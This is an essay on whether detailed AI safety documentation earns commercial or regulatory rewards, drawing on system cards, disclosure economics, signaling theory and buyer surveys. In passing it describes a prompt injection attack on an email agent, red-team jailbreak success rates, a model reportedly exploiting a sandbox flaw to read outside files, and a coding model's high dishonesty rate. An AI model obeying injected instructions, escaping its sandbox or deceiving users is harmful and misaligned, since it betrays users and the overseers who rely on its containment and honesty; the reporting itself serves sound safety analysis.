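# Do customers, governments and insurers reward detailed AI safety documentation?

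## What safety documentation is and why it is said to pay

Safety documentation is a developer's written account of how it tested an artificial intelligence (AI) model, what risks it found, which safeguards it added and where the model still fails. Developers publish some of it and share some only with buyers. Google researchers introduced the best-known format, the model card, in 2019. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have since moved to much longer reports, partly by choice and partly because California and the European Union now require them to disclose safety risks.

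Many people argue that detailed safety documentation benefits the developer that produces it. They say it helps the developer win customers and government contracts, get cheaper insurance and hire good staff, and that it leads regulators to treat the developer more leniently. Much of the argument's appeal is that, if it is right, commercial self-interest and public safety would favor the same thing. But the argument is hard to test without first defining which documents it covers and what counts as a reward.

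### The documents and their readers

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | Who is meant to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | A short account of intended use, training, test results and known limits | People choosing or building on a model |
| System card | The developer, usually at launch | A longer report on the safety tests and safeguards of a model as deployed | Deployers, outside researchers, journalists, regulators |
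| Safety framework | The developer | Standing rules for testing dangerous capabilities, and what the developer will do at set levels | Regulators, the public, the developer's own staff |
| Risk report | The developer, at intervals | An overall assessment of the risks from all its models | Regulators and outside experts |
| Certification | An outside body | A statement that a company or system meets a named standard, such as SOC 2 (control of customer data), ISO/IEC 42001 (management of AI) or AIUC-1 (AI agents) | Buyers' security teams, insurers |
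| Security questionnaire | The buyer asks, the seller answers | Questions about data handling, monitoring and response to incidents | The buyer's purchasing staff, usually in private |

Deployers are organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or work.

Developers use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. xAI, for example, calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the opening lines. System cards, the longer format, probably developed to fill a gap in model cards. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Safety frameworks, such as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), differ from both because they set rules for models that do not exist yet.

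### What "detailed" means

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to about 210 pages. (The two names cover one model. Fable is the general release, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.) Its pages on prompt injection show why such length can be useful. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while doing a task. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent sends those messages when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A company considering whether to let an agent read its email would want to know how often such attacks succeed.

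Anthropic's figures for coding work come from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and Gray Swan had trained it on those same scenarios, an advantage real attackers usually lack. An older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. A newer, stronger version succeeded in 56.87% and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With an extra filter that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it, the stronger version's success rate fell to 12.80%, but it still broke 36 scenarios at least once.

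Anthropic then investigated the failures and found that a separate cybersecurity filter had been sending about 64% of the requests to an older Claude model. With the extra filter off, every successful attack by the stronger version went through that older model. Shade failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs in earlier cards, and it reports elsewhere that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside.

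A deployer can act on this unflattering information because the deployer knows who attacked the system, how many attempts they had, which protections were on and where the weakness is.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out about three weeks earlier and is about 40 pages long. xAI states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, and roughly half the pages do that. The section on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, consists of a short description of the attacks and three success rates: 0.04% for a standard set, 3.9% for a test suite called StrongREJECT and 1.0% for longer attacks. A reader does not learn how many attacks xAI ran, how many tries each one had, or how the model does without its safeguards. There is no section on prompt injection at all, although Grok 4.6 is the default model in xAI's coding agent and in its add-ins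 for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

xAI's card does include results that got worse. The StrongREJECT rate worsened from 1.5% for the previous model, and a measure of dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. xAI calls its model cards "detailed" on its web page *Trust & Safety*, so a company's use of that word is, by itself, little evidence of how much its documentation discloses.

The gaps are wider for models further from the frontier. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that over 90% covered architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics, but safety information was often missing.

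Page count is a poor measure of detail, though. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong forum review by someone who reads these cards release after release, reports skipping parts of a 319-page one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra instead opens with a numbered list of the most important things to know. Buyers need information that is specific enough to check and use.

### The case that it pays

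A company that buys access to a model cannot look inside it. The company can test the model for a few weeks, but it will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand sessions, and it may be blamed when that failure affects its own customers. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible, for example, after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A document that reduces the buyer's uncertainty should therefore be valuable to the buyer, and the developer could gain some of that value through a faster sale or a higher price.

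The same reasoning applies to four other groups. Government agencies also buy AI and have to show that they did so carefully. Insurers tend to charge more for risks they can't estimate. Researchers and engineers who worry about AI may prefer an employer whose conduct they can inspect. A regulator with few inspectors has reason to send them to the companies it knows least about.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give probably the fullest statement of the argument by people with no commercial stake in it, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They argue that governments need information from developers to make purchases, write policy and target enforcement. They expect companies with sound practices to face fewer lawsuits, and they expect public disclosure to set off a "race to the top" by showing which developers lag behind. As a warning,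 they cite cigarette makers, which concealed their own research on smoking. The 1998 settlement that followed cost those companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The analogy is limited because the tobacco companies had to pay for hiding harm they knew about, and a thin model card is a much smaller offence. Bommasani and colleagues also say that developers gain protection from lawsuits only if their practices are good and an independent party has verified their claims, so a long document alone is not enough. Popular versions of the argument tend to omit this condition. The researchers also concede that the effects of transparency are often difficult to measure.

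Companies that sell compliance services make this case with fewer qualifications. Kairinos (2026), in *AI Safety Is Becoming a Sales Enabler*, writes that AI governance "shortens sales cycles, and wins business". Kairinos runs RAIDS AI, which sells monitoring of AI systems, and wrote the article with Drata, which sells software that automates compliance. The article gives no figures for sales or the length of sales cycles. It is more useful as a record of what purchasing teams have begun to ask, such as how a vendor monitors its system's outputs, which controls take over if a model misbehaves, and what the vendor would do after an incident.

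Developers make the argument as well. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile (Kahn, 2025), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. This is better evidence than a vendor's own claim because it describes actual buyers and the reason for their preference. But that reason was the model's security, and the profile does not report anyone choosing Claude because of a system card.

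### What it costs

Safety documentation takes staff time, probably more for testing than for writing. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic brought in panels of specialists in chemical and biological defence. An outside group also gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The work continues after publication. xAI reissued its Grok 4.6 card five days after the first version, with corrected results on four tests.

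Documentation can also delay a launch, because a system card appears with the model and its tests or text may not be finished in time. The developer then comes out ahead only if the document brings in more than the sales lost during the delay. Those losses may be large because, as Kahn notes, performance rankings in the industry can change overnight.

A candid document also gives rivals and critics more material than a vaguer one would. When the newsletter Interconnects attacked an earlier Anthropic release in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, what it called "the damaging part" was a passage in Anthropic's own system card about safeguards that restricted the model's use for developing frontier AI.

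Bommasani and colleagues reply that these burdens are smaller than they look, because companies already produce much of the information for internal use and lose little by publishing what their competitors already know. That seems right for a developer that would run the tests anyway, since documentation adds only the writing and the exposure. A developer that would otherwise skip the tests also has to pay for them.

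### Entry requirements and graded rewards

Suppose a bank only considers AI vendors that supply a model card. One vendor submits 10 pages and another submits 200, and the bank's purchasing team marks both as meeting the requirement. The card makes both vendors eligible for the sale, but the second gains nothing from its extra 190 pages. This is an entry requirement, which rewards anyone who supplies the document, however thin it is. If the longer card had got its vendor a faster review or a higher price, that would have been a graded reward, which grows with the detail or quality of the document.

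The claim that *thorough* documentation pays holds only if the rewards increase with the level of detail. If documentation is purely an entry requirement, the most profitable choice is to write the cheapest document that passes. Real cases can fall in between. For example, a bank might require test results for prompt injection, in which case more detail helps the vendor only until it meets that requirement. A government rule that requires vendors to provide a model card could work in any of these ways, depending on how officials use the card.

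*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. The study measured each card's depth by counting governance-related keywords and found no meaningful relationship between depth and downloads, which accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Which company had written the card predicted its depth much better.

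When nearly every model has a card, having one does not set a model apart, and among these models users do not seem to favor those with more detailed cards. The result does not support a much stronger conclusion, because a keyword count is a crude measure, free downloads are not purchases, and all 500 models were already popular.

### What would count as a measured payoff

Measuring the benefit of a safety document requires finding a difference in sales, price, insurance premium, hiring or enforcement and tracing it to the document. The tracing is hard because developers that write long system cards also differ from their rivals in other ways. Anthropic, for example, publishes long cards and has strong sales to businesses. Kahn attributes those sales largely to better performance at tasks that businesses care about, especially coding, and adds that a close partnership with Amazon, which owns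 the largest cloud-computing service, brought in customers. Either of these confounders, or rival explanations, could account for the sales even if no one had opened a system card.

Better evidence would hold the model fixed and vary the document. An experimenter could show buyers the same product with thin or thick documentation and see which they choose. Evidence could also come from a public agency's scoring sheet that awards points for the quality of a system card, or an insurer's price list that includes a discount for one. Cases where a developer skipped the document tend to be weaker evidence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, a type of report that *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes as industry-standard. Because Grok 4 was also a new model, any change in xAI's sales would combine the effect of the missing card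 with the effects of everything else that was new.

People can also easily credit documentation with a reward that was for something related, most obviously safety itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a complete report as proof of good testing, although completeness measures only the reporting. Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a developer will follow it either. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% a week after publishing a framework that set the limit at 50%. xAI argued in the model card that the result was not a serious concern for a model meant for coding. Outsiders could spot the mismatch only because xAI had published both numbers, so the documentation was useful even though it did not show that the model was safe.

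Data security is another subject that is related to AI safety but distinct from it. A buyer who asks for a SOC 2 report wants to know whether the vendor will protect the buyer's files, and learns very little from a good report about whether someone could persuade the model to help a criminal. When buyers say they pay for "security" or "trust", they may well mean the protection of their files.

A company's public stance can bring rewards and penalties separate from those for its safety documentation. Kahn describes how Anthropic angered officials in the Trump administration by warning about AI's dangers and endorsing California's disclosure law. The officials were reacting to the company's politics, and they would presumably have been just as angry if its system cards had been much shorter.

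## What economic theory predicts

Economists have long studied whether sellers gain by publishing the quality of their products, mostly in markets such as food, hospital care and health insurance. Their best-known result supports a stronger case for disclosure than most advocates of AI documentation make, but it depends on conditions that AI only partly meets.

### Why silence should cost a seller money

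Economists call this result unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose four developers sell access to AI models that differ only in how safe they are. A fully informed buyer would pay $100 a month for the safest model, $80 for the next, then $60 and $40. If none of the developers publishes safety test results, buyers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $70. The developers of the two safest models could charge more if buyers knew how safe their models were, so they publish their results. Buyers now know that the remaining developers have the two less safe models, and they offer $50, the average for those two. The developer of the $60 model can then charge more by publishing too. Buyers correctly conclude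 that the last silent developer has the least safe model, and they pay $40 for it.

The same reasoning applies to each item in a document. If buyers thought the way Grossman and Milgrom describe, they would assume from the missing prompt injection results in xAI's Grok 4.6 card that the model does very badly on those tests, and xAI would want to publish its figures unless they were terrible. Every omission would lose the developer sales, so more thorough documentation would earn a greater reward.

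But the reward depends on the quality of the model, not the length of its documentation, and developers as a group gain nothing by publishing. They collect $280 in total whether they all publish or all stay silent. Publishing only moves money from the developers of less safe models to the developers of safer ones. The developer of the $60 model earns $10 less than when everyone was silent, and publishes only because it would earn even less by staying silent alone.

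### Where AI departs from the theory

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions for the result. For example, disclosure is free, sellers know the quality of their own products, everyone agrees on a single scale of quality, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. The information also has to be verifiable.

Disclosing AI safety information costs money. Suppose publishing costs each developer in the example the equivalent of $15 a month per customer. The developer of the $80 model still publishes, because it keeps $65 instead of the $50 it would get by staying silent. The developer of the $60 model would keep only $45, so it stays silent alongside the weakest. Customers then judge silence less harshly, because a silent developer may be merely mediocre. Large developers can spread the cost over more customers than small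 ones can. Dranove and Jin cite a study in which tighter disclosure rules drove smaller American companies off a bulletin board where shares traded outside the main exchanges.

AI developers also often don't know how safe their models are until they pay for tests. A buyer who finds no prompt injection test results can't tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test. A developer can therefore withhold a bad result without buyers knowing it has one, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to test. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem in medicine, where a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all.

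Verifying a system card is even harder, because most of its figures come from tests that the developer ran or commissioned, and a buyer usually can't repeat them. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and they suggest outside audits and independent benchmarks as partial remedies. But the value of an outside body's approval depends on how well it checks. Dranove and Jin report a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy. Sites with its certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, which the researcher attributed to TRUSTe issuing certificates without much verification.

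Unravelling also requires buyers to notice when a developer discloses nothing. If disclosure is free in the four-developer example, but three quarters of buyers ignore silence and keep offering the $70 average, the developer of the $60 model can stay silent and collect $70 from those buyers and $50 from the rest. That averages $65, more than the $60 it would get by publishing, so it has no reason to publish.

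Something like this seems to have happened with salad dressing. Fat content should be an easy case for unravelling, because it is a single number that a producer can measure cheaply and anyone can check. Yet before American law required nutrition labels, many producers of higher-fat dressings left it off their packaging. Once they had to disclose it, sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly, so leaving it off had been helping those dressings sell. Withholding jailbreak rates should work at least as well, because they are harder to measure and check.

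AI developers also leave gaps in what they disclose. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for explaining how the company acquires training data. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes the data only by broad source, such as public internet material and information from partners. Buyers probably did not assume the worst and leave because of these gaps.

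Studies of report cards for health insurance and hospitals show how much buyers use quality information published by third parties. One estimate in Dranove and Jin's review is that published ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change their health plan. The ratings were worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice they changed, but only $1.11 when averaged over all the retirees. General Motors employees responded to overall scores but ignored the specific measures behind them, which suggests that buyers may not reward detail. A company buying AI has more at stake than a pensioner and has staff to study the options, so it may make more use of detailed information if its staff can understand a system card.

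The same review offers some encouraging evidence that buyers react to surprises. When New York published report cards on heart surgery, highly ranked hospitals did not generally gain much business, but hospitals whose rankings differed from what people already believed saw significant changes in business. A hospital that scored far below expectations stood to lose about $1.4 million a year. Customers of a developer such as Anthropic probably expect a safe model already, which suggests that a good system card would attract little extra business and a bad one could drive some away.

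Even buyers who read everything may not reward disclosure. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that a firm may prefer to stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing, whether its product is good or bad. Disclosure can make products easier to compare, so customers switch more readily when prices differ and sellers have to cut prices. Dranove and Jin describe a plausible real case in their review. Only about half of American health maintenance organizations, a type of insurer, published their quality scores through the national body that collects them. Some had already submitted their data and asked the body not to publish the scores, so the cost of measuring can't have been the main reason.

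Disclosure can also reduce demand for a whole industry's products. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful than others. A developer that publishes evidence of a weakness common to all current models may similarly lead some customers to delay buying AI from any company.

### Warnings that help a rival

Competitors can often read evidence that a model is dangerous as evidence that it is powerful. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders patch the weakness, but a rival may conclude from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories that really are ahead lose the most from this, so they stay silent more often.

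This has an odd consequence for anyone who wants to reward disclosure. In an example with invented numbers that satisfy Ding's equations, 60% of the laboratories that find a dangerous capability are well ahead. The rival finds it worthwhile to speed up only if it thinks the laboratory has at least a 50% chance of being well ahead. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is well ahead loses 2 units and any other loses 1. Publishing makes a laboratory lose between 0 and 5 units, with every amount equally likely.

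| | Reward of 1 unit | Reward of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish | 10% | 20% |
| Other laboratories that publish | 15% | 30% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 25% | 50% |

Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one prompts the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. The rival can't speed up after every warning, because the advanced laboratories would then mostly stop issuing warnings. The remaining warnings would come largely from laboratories that were not ahead, so the rival would have little reason to speed up.

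Ding's motivating case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic nonetheless published a 244-page system card for it, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding says public records can't establish whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

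Ding's model covers only the part of a system card that warns about dangerous capabilities. Real cards may reveal more to rivals than the warnings in Ding's model, since they usually include scores that show an AI system's abilities directly. But once the system is on sale, a rival can measure many of those abilities itself.

### Documents as costly signals

A safety document could also benefit the company that publishes it even if hardly anyone read it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that an action can reveal something about the person who takes it, provided that the action would be harder for someone of lower quality. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and investment, describes such signals as credible when they require "differential knowledge and effort to produce".

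Suppose a careful developer can produce a thorough system card for $10 million, because it runs most of the tests anyway, while a careless developer would have to spend $40 million, because it would need to set up a testing program from nothing. If a thorough card leads to sales that bring in $30 million of extra profit, only the careful developer will produce one. Buyers can then treat the card as a sign of care without studying its contents.

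The card stops working as a signal if the careless developer can produce a convincing one for less than $30 million. Both developers will then publish cards, and buyers will learn nothing from them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Length is very easy to fake, especially now that language models can write polished text for almost nothing.

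Embarrassing results are much harder to fake than reassurance. A careless developer would probably not invite a test like Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1, and would be reluctant to publish the result. By Spence's logic, that result should do more for Anthropic's credibility than many pages of reassurance. False statements also carry legal risk, because documents can be used as evidence in court.

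CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals a little differently from Spence, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. CSET describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** public commitments, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs:** costs built in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
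- **Installment costs:** costs that fall in the future, such as continuing verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** costs that come up front but that the sender may offset later, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A safety framework is best classed as a tying-hands signal, because outsiders can criticize the developer for breaking it. A system card is closer to a sunk-cost signal, because the developer has already paid for the tests when it publishes the results.

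CSET also compares two real signals, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot. Researchers liked the system card, but CSET thought it was less effective as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had responded by speeding up or bypassing their own safety reviews. CSET was more impressed by Anthropic's delay, because the company risked losing revenue by waiting until someone else released a similar product.

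The delay was convincing because it was expensive, and CSET describes its purpose as encouraging better industry norms, not recovering its cost through a larger market share. This complicates the claim that documentation pays. Such a delay would pay commercially only if the people it convinced spent enough to cover what the developer gave up.

### Who pays for a safer model

A buyer may believe everything in a system card and still not pay the developer what the safety is worth. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice, as Air Canada's did, the agency bears the cost and the developer does not. Events happen in this order:

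1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each business bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps. More safety training means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns.

The developer underinvests because it bargains in step 2, after it has spent its money on safety, and can no longer withhold that spending if the offers are low. The business and the developer split what the business gains from using the model. If they have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the developer pays the whole cost of its safety training but receives half the benefit.

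In Tsoy's formulas, the size of the shortfall depends on φ, the developer's share of the gain, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the developer's general safety training carries over to each customer's particular use. As long as customers still do some safety training themselves, the developer invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximize the combined profits of the developer and its customers. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, it invests a quarter of that amount. It invests even less if it charges by the token (a small chunk of text) instead of by subscription. Customers would be better off paying jointly for a safer model, but they don't because each bargains alone.

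Competition, by contrast, pushes the businesses toward more safety. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies, which benefits the agency without adding customers to the industry. Each business aims for twice the level of safety that would maximize industry profit if there are six businesses, their products are fairly similar (0.75 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs halve whenever safety training doubles. That level isn't necessarily too high for the public, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

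Tsoy gives some support to the idea that safety helps sell AI models, since businesses under competitive pressure want safer ones. But the developer receives only part of the value. When Tsoy adds rival developers to the analysis, safety investment stays the same and the developer's fees fall.

Tsoy models investment in safety rather than documentation, and assumes that businesses already know how safe the developer's training has made the AI. Real buyers don't know this. A developer that can't demonstrate safety can hardly charge for it, so it might need documentation to collect any of its share of what the safety is worth to customers. This is the best argument for documentation that Tsoy's work supports, and it still limits the reward to that share.

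Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce. This matters because much of a frontier system card covers harm to people who are not party to the sale. A travel agency, for example, gains very little from knowing how Anthropic's crop disease exercise turned out. The sections that matter most to the public may well be the ones developers have the least commercial reason to write.

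### The claim of competitive advantage

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that comprehensive documentation gives AI developers a competitive advantage while making AI safer, and that current secrecy leaves everyone worse off. They draw their evidence from nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity.

Kierans and colleagues' best case is nuclear energy. They cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company governs its risks can reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. This would be a graded reward, because it goes to operators that do more than the regulator requires. But the paper gives no figures for premiums or borrowing costs, and nuclear operators, unlike AI developers, don't risk losing their customers to a competitor that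 launches two weeks earlier. The paper also describes how Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal compliance procedures while ignoring serious safety problems before the Fukushima disaster, so a company can produce plenty of paperwork and still be unsafe.

In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires documentation throughout the life of a piece of software. Kierans and colleagues argue that such rules helped innovation by making legal liability more predictable, though they concede that the rules may also add to development time and cost. Even if they're right, every competitor must follow the rules to enter the market, so the rules don't give any one company an advantage over the others.

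The health care case is about missing documentation. When a patient is harmed after a doctor uses an AI system, it can be very hard to establish whether the doctor or the software was at fault. This difficulty is a good reason to want better records, but the case doesn't involve a company that profited from keeping them.

In cybersecurity, developers and users both benefit from coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw gives the developer time to fix it before telling the public. However, this works by keeping information private for a while, so it is an odd precedent for publishing more about an AI system at launch.

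None of the four cases includes a measured gain in sales. Some of the promised savings, such as cheaper insurance through certification, depend on schemes that Kierans and colleagues want governments and standards bodies to create. They also admit that some firms may gain a short-term advantage from secrecy. Because a new model can overtake the leader within months, much of the competition between developers is over short-term advantage. The cases make it plausible that documentation helps where a law, court or insurer demands it, which is a narrower claim than that it gives firms a competitive advantage.

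### What a delayed launch would cost

The size of the reward needed depends partly on how much revenue a company loses when documentation delays a model. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week, or $68 billion a year if sales held steady. The other numbers below are illustrative and assume that a new model raises total revenue by 5% or 20%, that documentation delays it by one week or four, and that the company never recovers the sales it misses during the delay.

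| Increase in revenue from the new model | Delay | Sales lost | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | $65 million | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4 weeks | $260 million | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1 week | $260 million | 0.4% |
| 20% | 4 weeks | $1.05 billion | 1.5% |

In the mildest case, the document would break even if it added 0.1% to a year's sales, which a few large contracts might do. An extra $1.05 billion would be much harder to achieve.

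Writing the documentation costs little by comparison. If 50 people, each costing $500,000 a year, spent three months on a system card, it would cost about $6 million, or a tenth of the loss from the shortest delay in the table. For a startup with annual revenue of $50 million, though, that would be about an eighth of the year's revenue.

Permanently losing customers would change the result more than anything in the table. If 1% of Anthropic's revenue moved permanently to a rival during the wait, the company would lose $680 million a year, more than ten times the cost of the one-week delay in the mildest case. Tsoy points out that businesses often build their systems around a particular model, which makes switching expensive. This should keep most customers from leaving for a few weeks, but it also makes those who do leave hard to win back.

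A delay might also postpone later revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3% a week. If a one-week delay postponed all later growth by a week, revenue would stay about 3% lower than without the delay for as long as that pace lasted. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since growth also depends on computing capacity and sales staff, which a late system card does not affect.

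Many documents need not delay a model's launch. A developer can write most of a card while it is still training and testing the model, and then it has to recover only the roughly $6 million it spends, about 0.01% of Anthropic's yearly sales. It can also publish a short card at launch and a fuller one later, although customers who decide at launch won't have the fuller one. If a test reveals a serious flaw, the developer needs time to fix it whether or not it publishes the result, so that delay is due to safety work rather than documentation.

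Even the largest reward needed in the table, 1.5% of a year's sales, would be hard to detect in the accounts of a company that grew by 47% in three months. Anthropic's total revenue would look much the same whether its system cards earned several times what they cost or lost money.

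## Surveys and experiments: what buyers say and choose

A developer's accounts are too noisy to show whether its system cards pay for themselves, but researchers can ask buyers what influenced a purchase, or change what buyers read about a product and see whether they choose differently. Business buyers say that security matters a great deal to them. Experiments with certificates, labels and model cards have mostly found small or uncertain effects on behavior, but the samples have usually been too small to rule out a reward large enough to cover the cost of the documentation.

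### What buyers say

Two venture capital firms survey companies that buy AI models, and both have a financial interest in the answers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024) and 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and 100 senior executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026).

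The best independent survey is probably Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Morning Consult is a polling company and discloses no stake in an AI developer. It surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees.

| Survey | Wording | Result | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | "Security and safety considerations" | 46% gave it as a reason for moving to a new model, against 44% for price and 42% for performance | Anthropic |
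| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Security and compliance | 22% gave it as a reason for switching, against 61% for performance and 36% for price | Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Security | Gained ground on accuracy as a buying criterion, as did cost | OpenAI |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Data security | One of three main reasons for preferring closed models | OpenAI |
| Morning Consult, 2026 (largest companies) | "Security, privacy or data governance" | 48% of those that changed their AI setup called it a major reason, against 49% for quality and 22% for cost | None disclosed |

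Safety came first among the reasons in Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, but this is weaker evidence that safety attracts buyers than the ranking suggests. The top four reasons add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give several, and a sample of 600 has a margin of error of about four points. The order of the four could easily be chance. Menlo also explains Anthropic's gains that year by performance, saying that some companies switched when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art.

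The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, only 1% of respondents mentioned price as a concern when choosing AI applications, but 44% cited it as a reason for changing the underlying model.

The mid-2025 figures come from Menlo's chart, as the German technology site heise reported it in *Changing of the guard*. I would be wary of reading the fall from 46% to 22% as buyers losing interest in safety within a year, even if the drop is too large to be sampling error. Menlo had switched from surveying IT decision-makers to surveying people who build AI applications, and the answer no longer included the word "safety". Only 11% of the builders, about 17 of the 150, had changed vendor in the past year. If only those 17 gave reasons, 22% would be about four people.

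The builders' choices are more informative than their stated views. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey were using the new Sonnet model, and Menlo Ventures found that builders moved to the best model even when older ones became ten times cheaper. Some may have read the system card first, but the speed of the switch suggests that few waited for a long review.

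Investors' surveys deserve some suspicion. Menlo and a16z disagree about which developer leads the business market, and each names the one it has invested in. Their samples differ, which could explain the disagreement without bias. Wang and colleagues say they excluded startups and did not sample respondents randomly.

Morning Consult's results are the most favorable to the argument. At the largest companies, 78% of managers called accuracy very important in choosing a platform, 75% said the same of "security, privacy and data handling", and 73% said so of legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors. These buyers seem willing to pay for qualities related to safety.

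### What "security" covers

Buyers in these surveys mostly want their own data protected. Morning Consult's wording makes this fairly explicit. Menlo Ventures' 2024 wording does not, so a manager worried about leaked customer files and one worried about dangerous answers would have picked the same option. When Menlo listed the causes of failed AI pilots separately, data privacy accounted for 21% and hallucinations, where a model makes things up, for 15%.

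The a16z surveys show how broadly the word "security" can be used. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that large companies used open models partly because running them on their own premises kept their data secure. In 2026, a16z reported data security as a reason to prefer closed models, and called this surprising. Both views are possible because one company may trust its own servers and another may trust OpenAI's, but neither view depends on how well a model resists jailbreaks. In its 2024 survey, a16z had used "control" to mean both the security of a company's data and an understanding of why a model gives certain outputs.

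None of these firms reports a result about system cards, model cards or published safety tests. The closest result is from a16z, which found in 2025 that buyers increasingly used outside rankings such as LM Arena as a first filter. LM Arena ranks models by having people vote on which of two gave the better answer. Buyers then ran their own trials. One executive told Wang and colleagues, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things." Buyers therefore use published information to narrow their options, but the information they mentioned was about performance.

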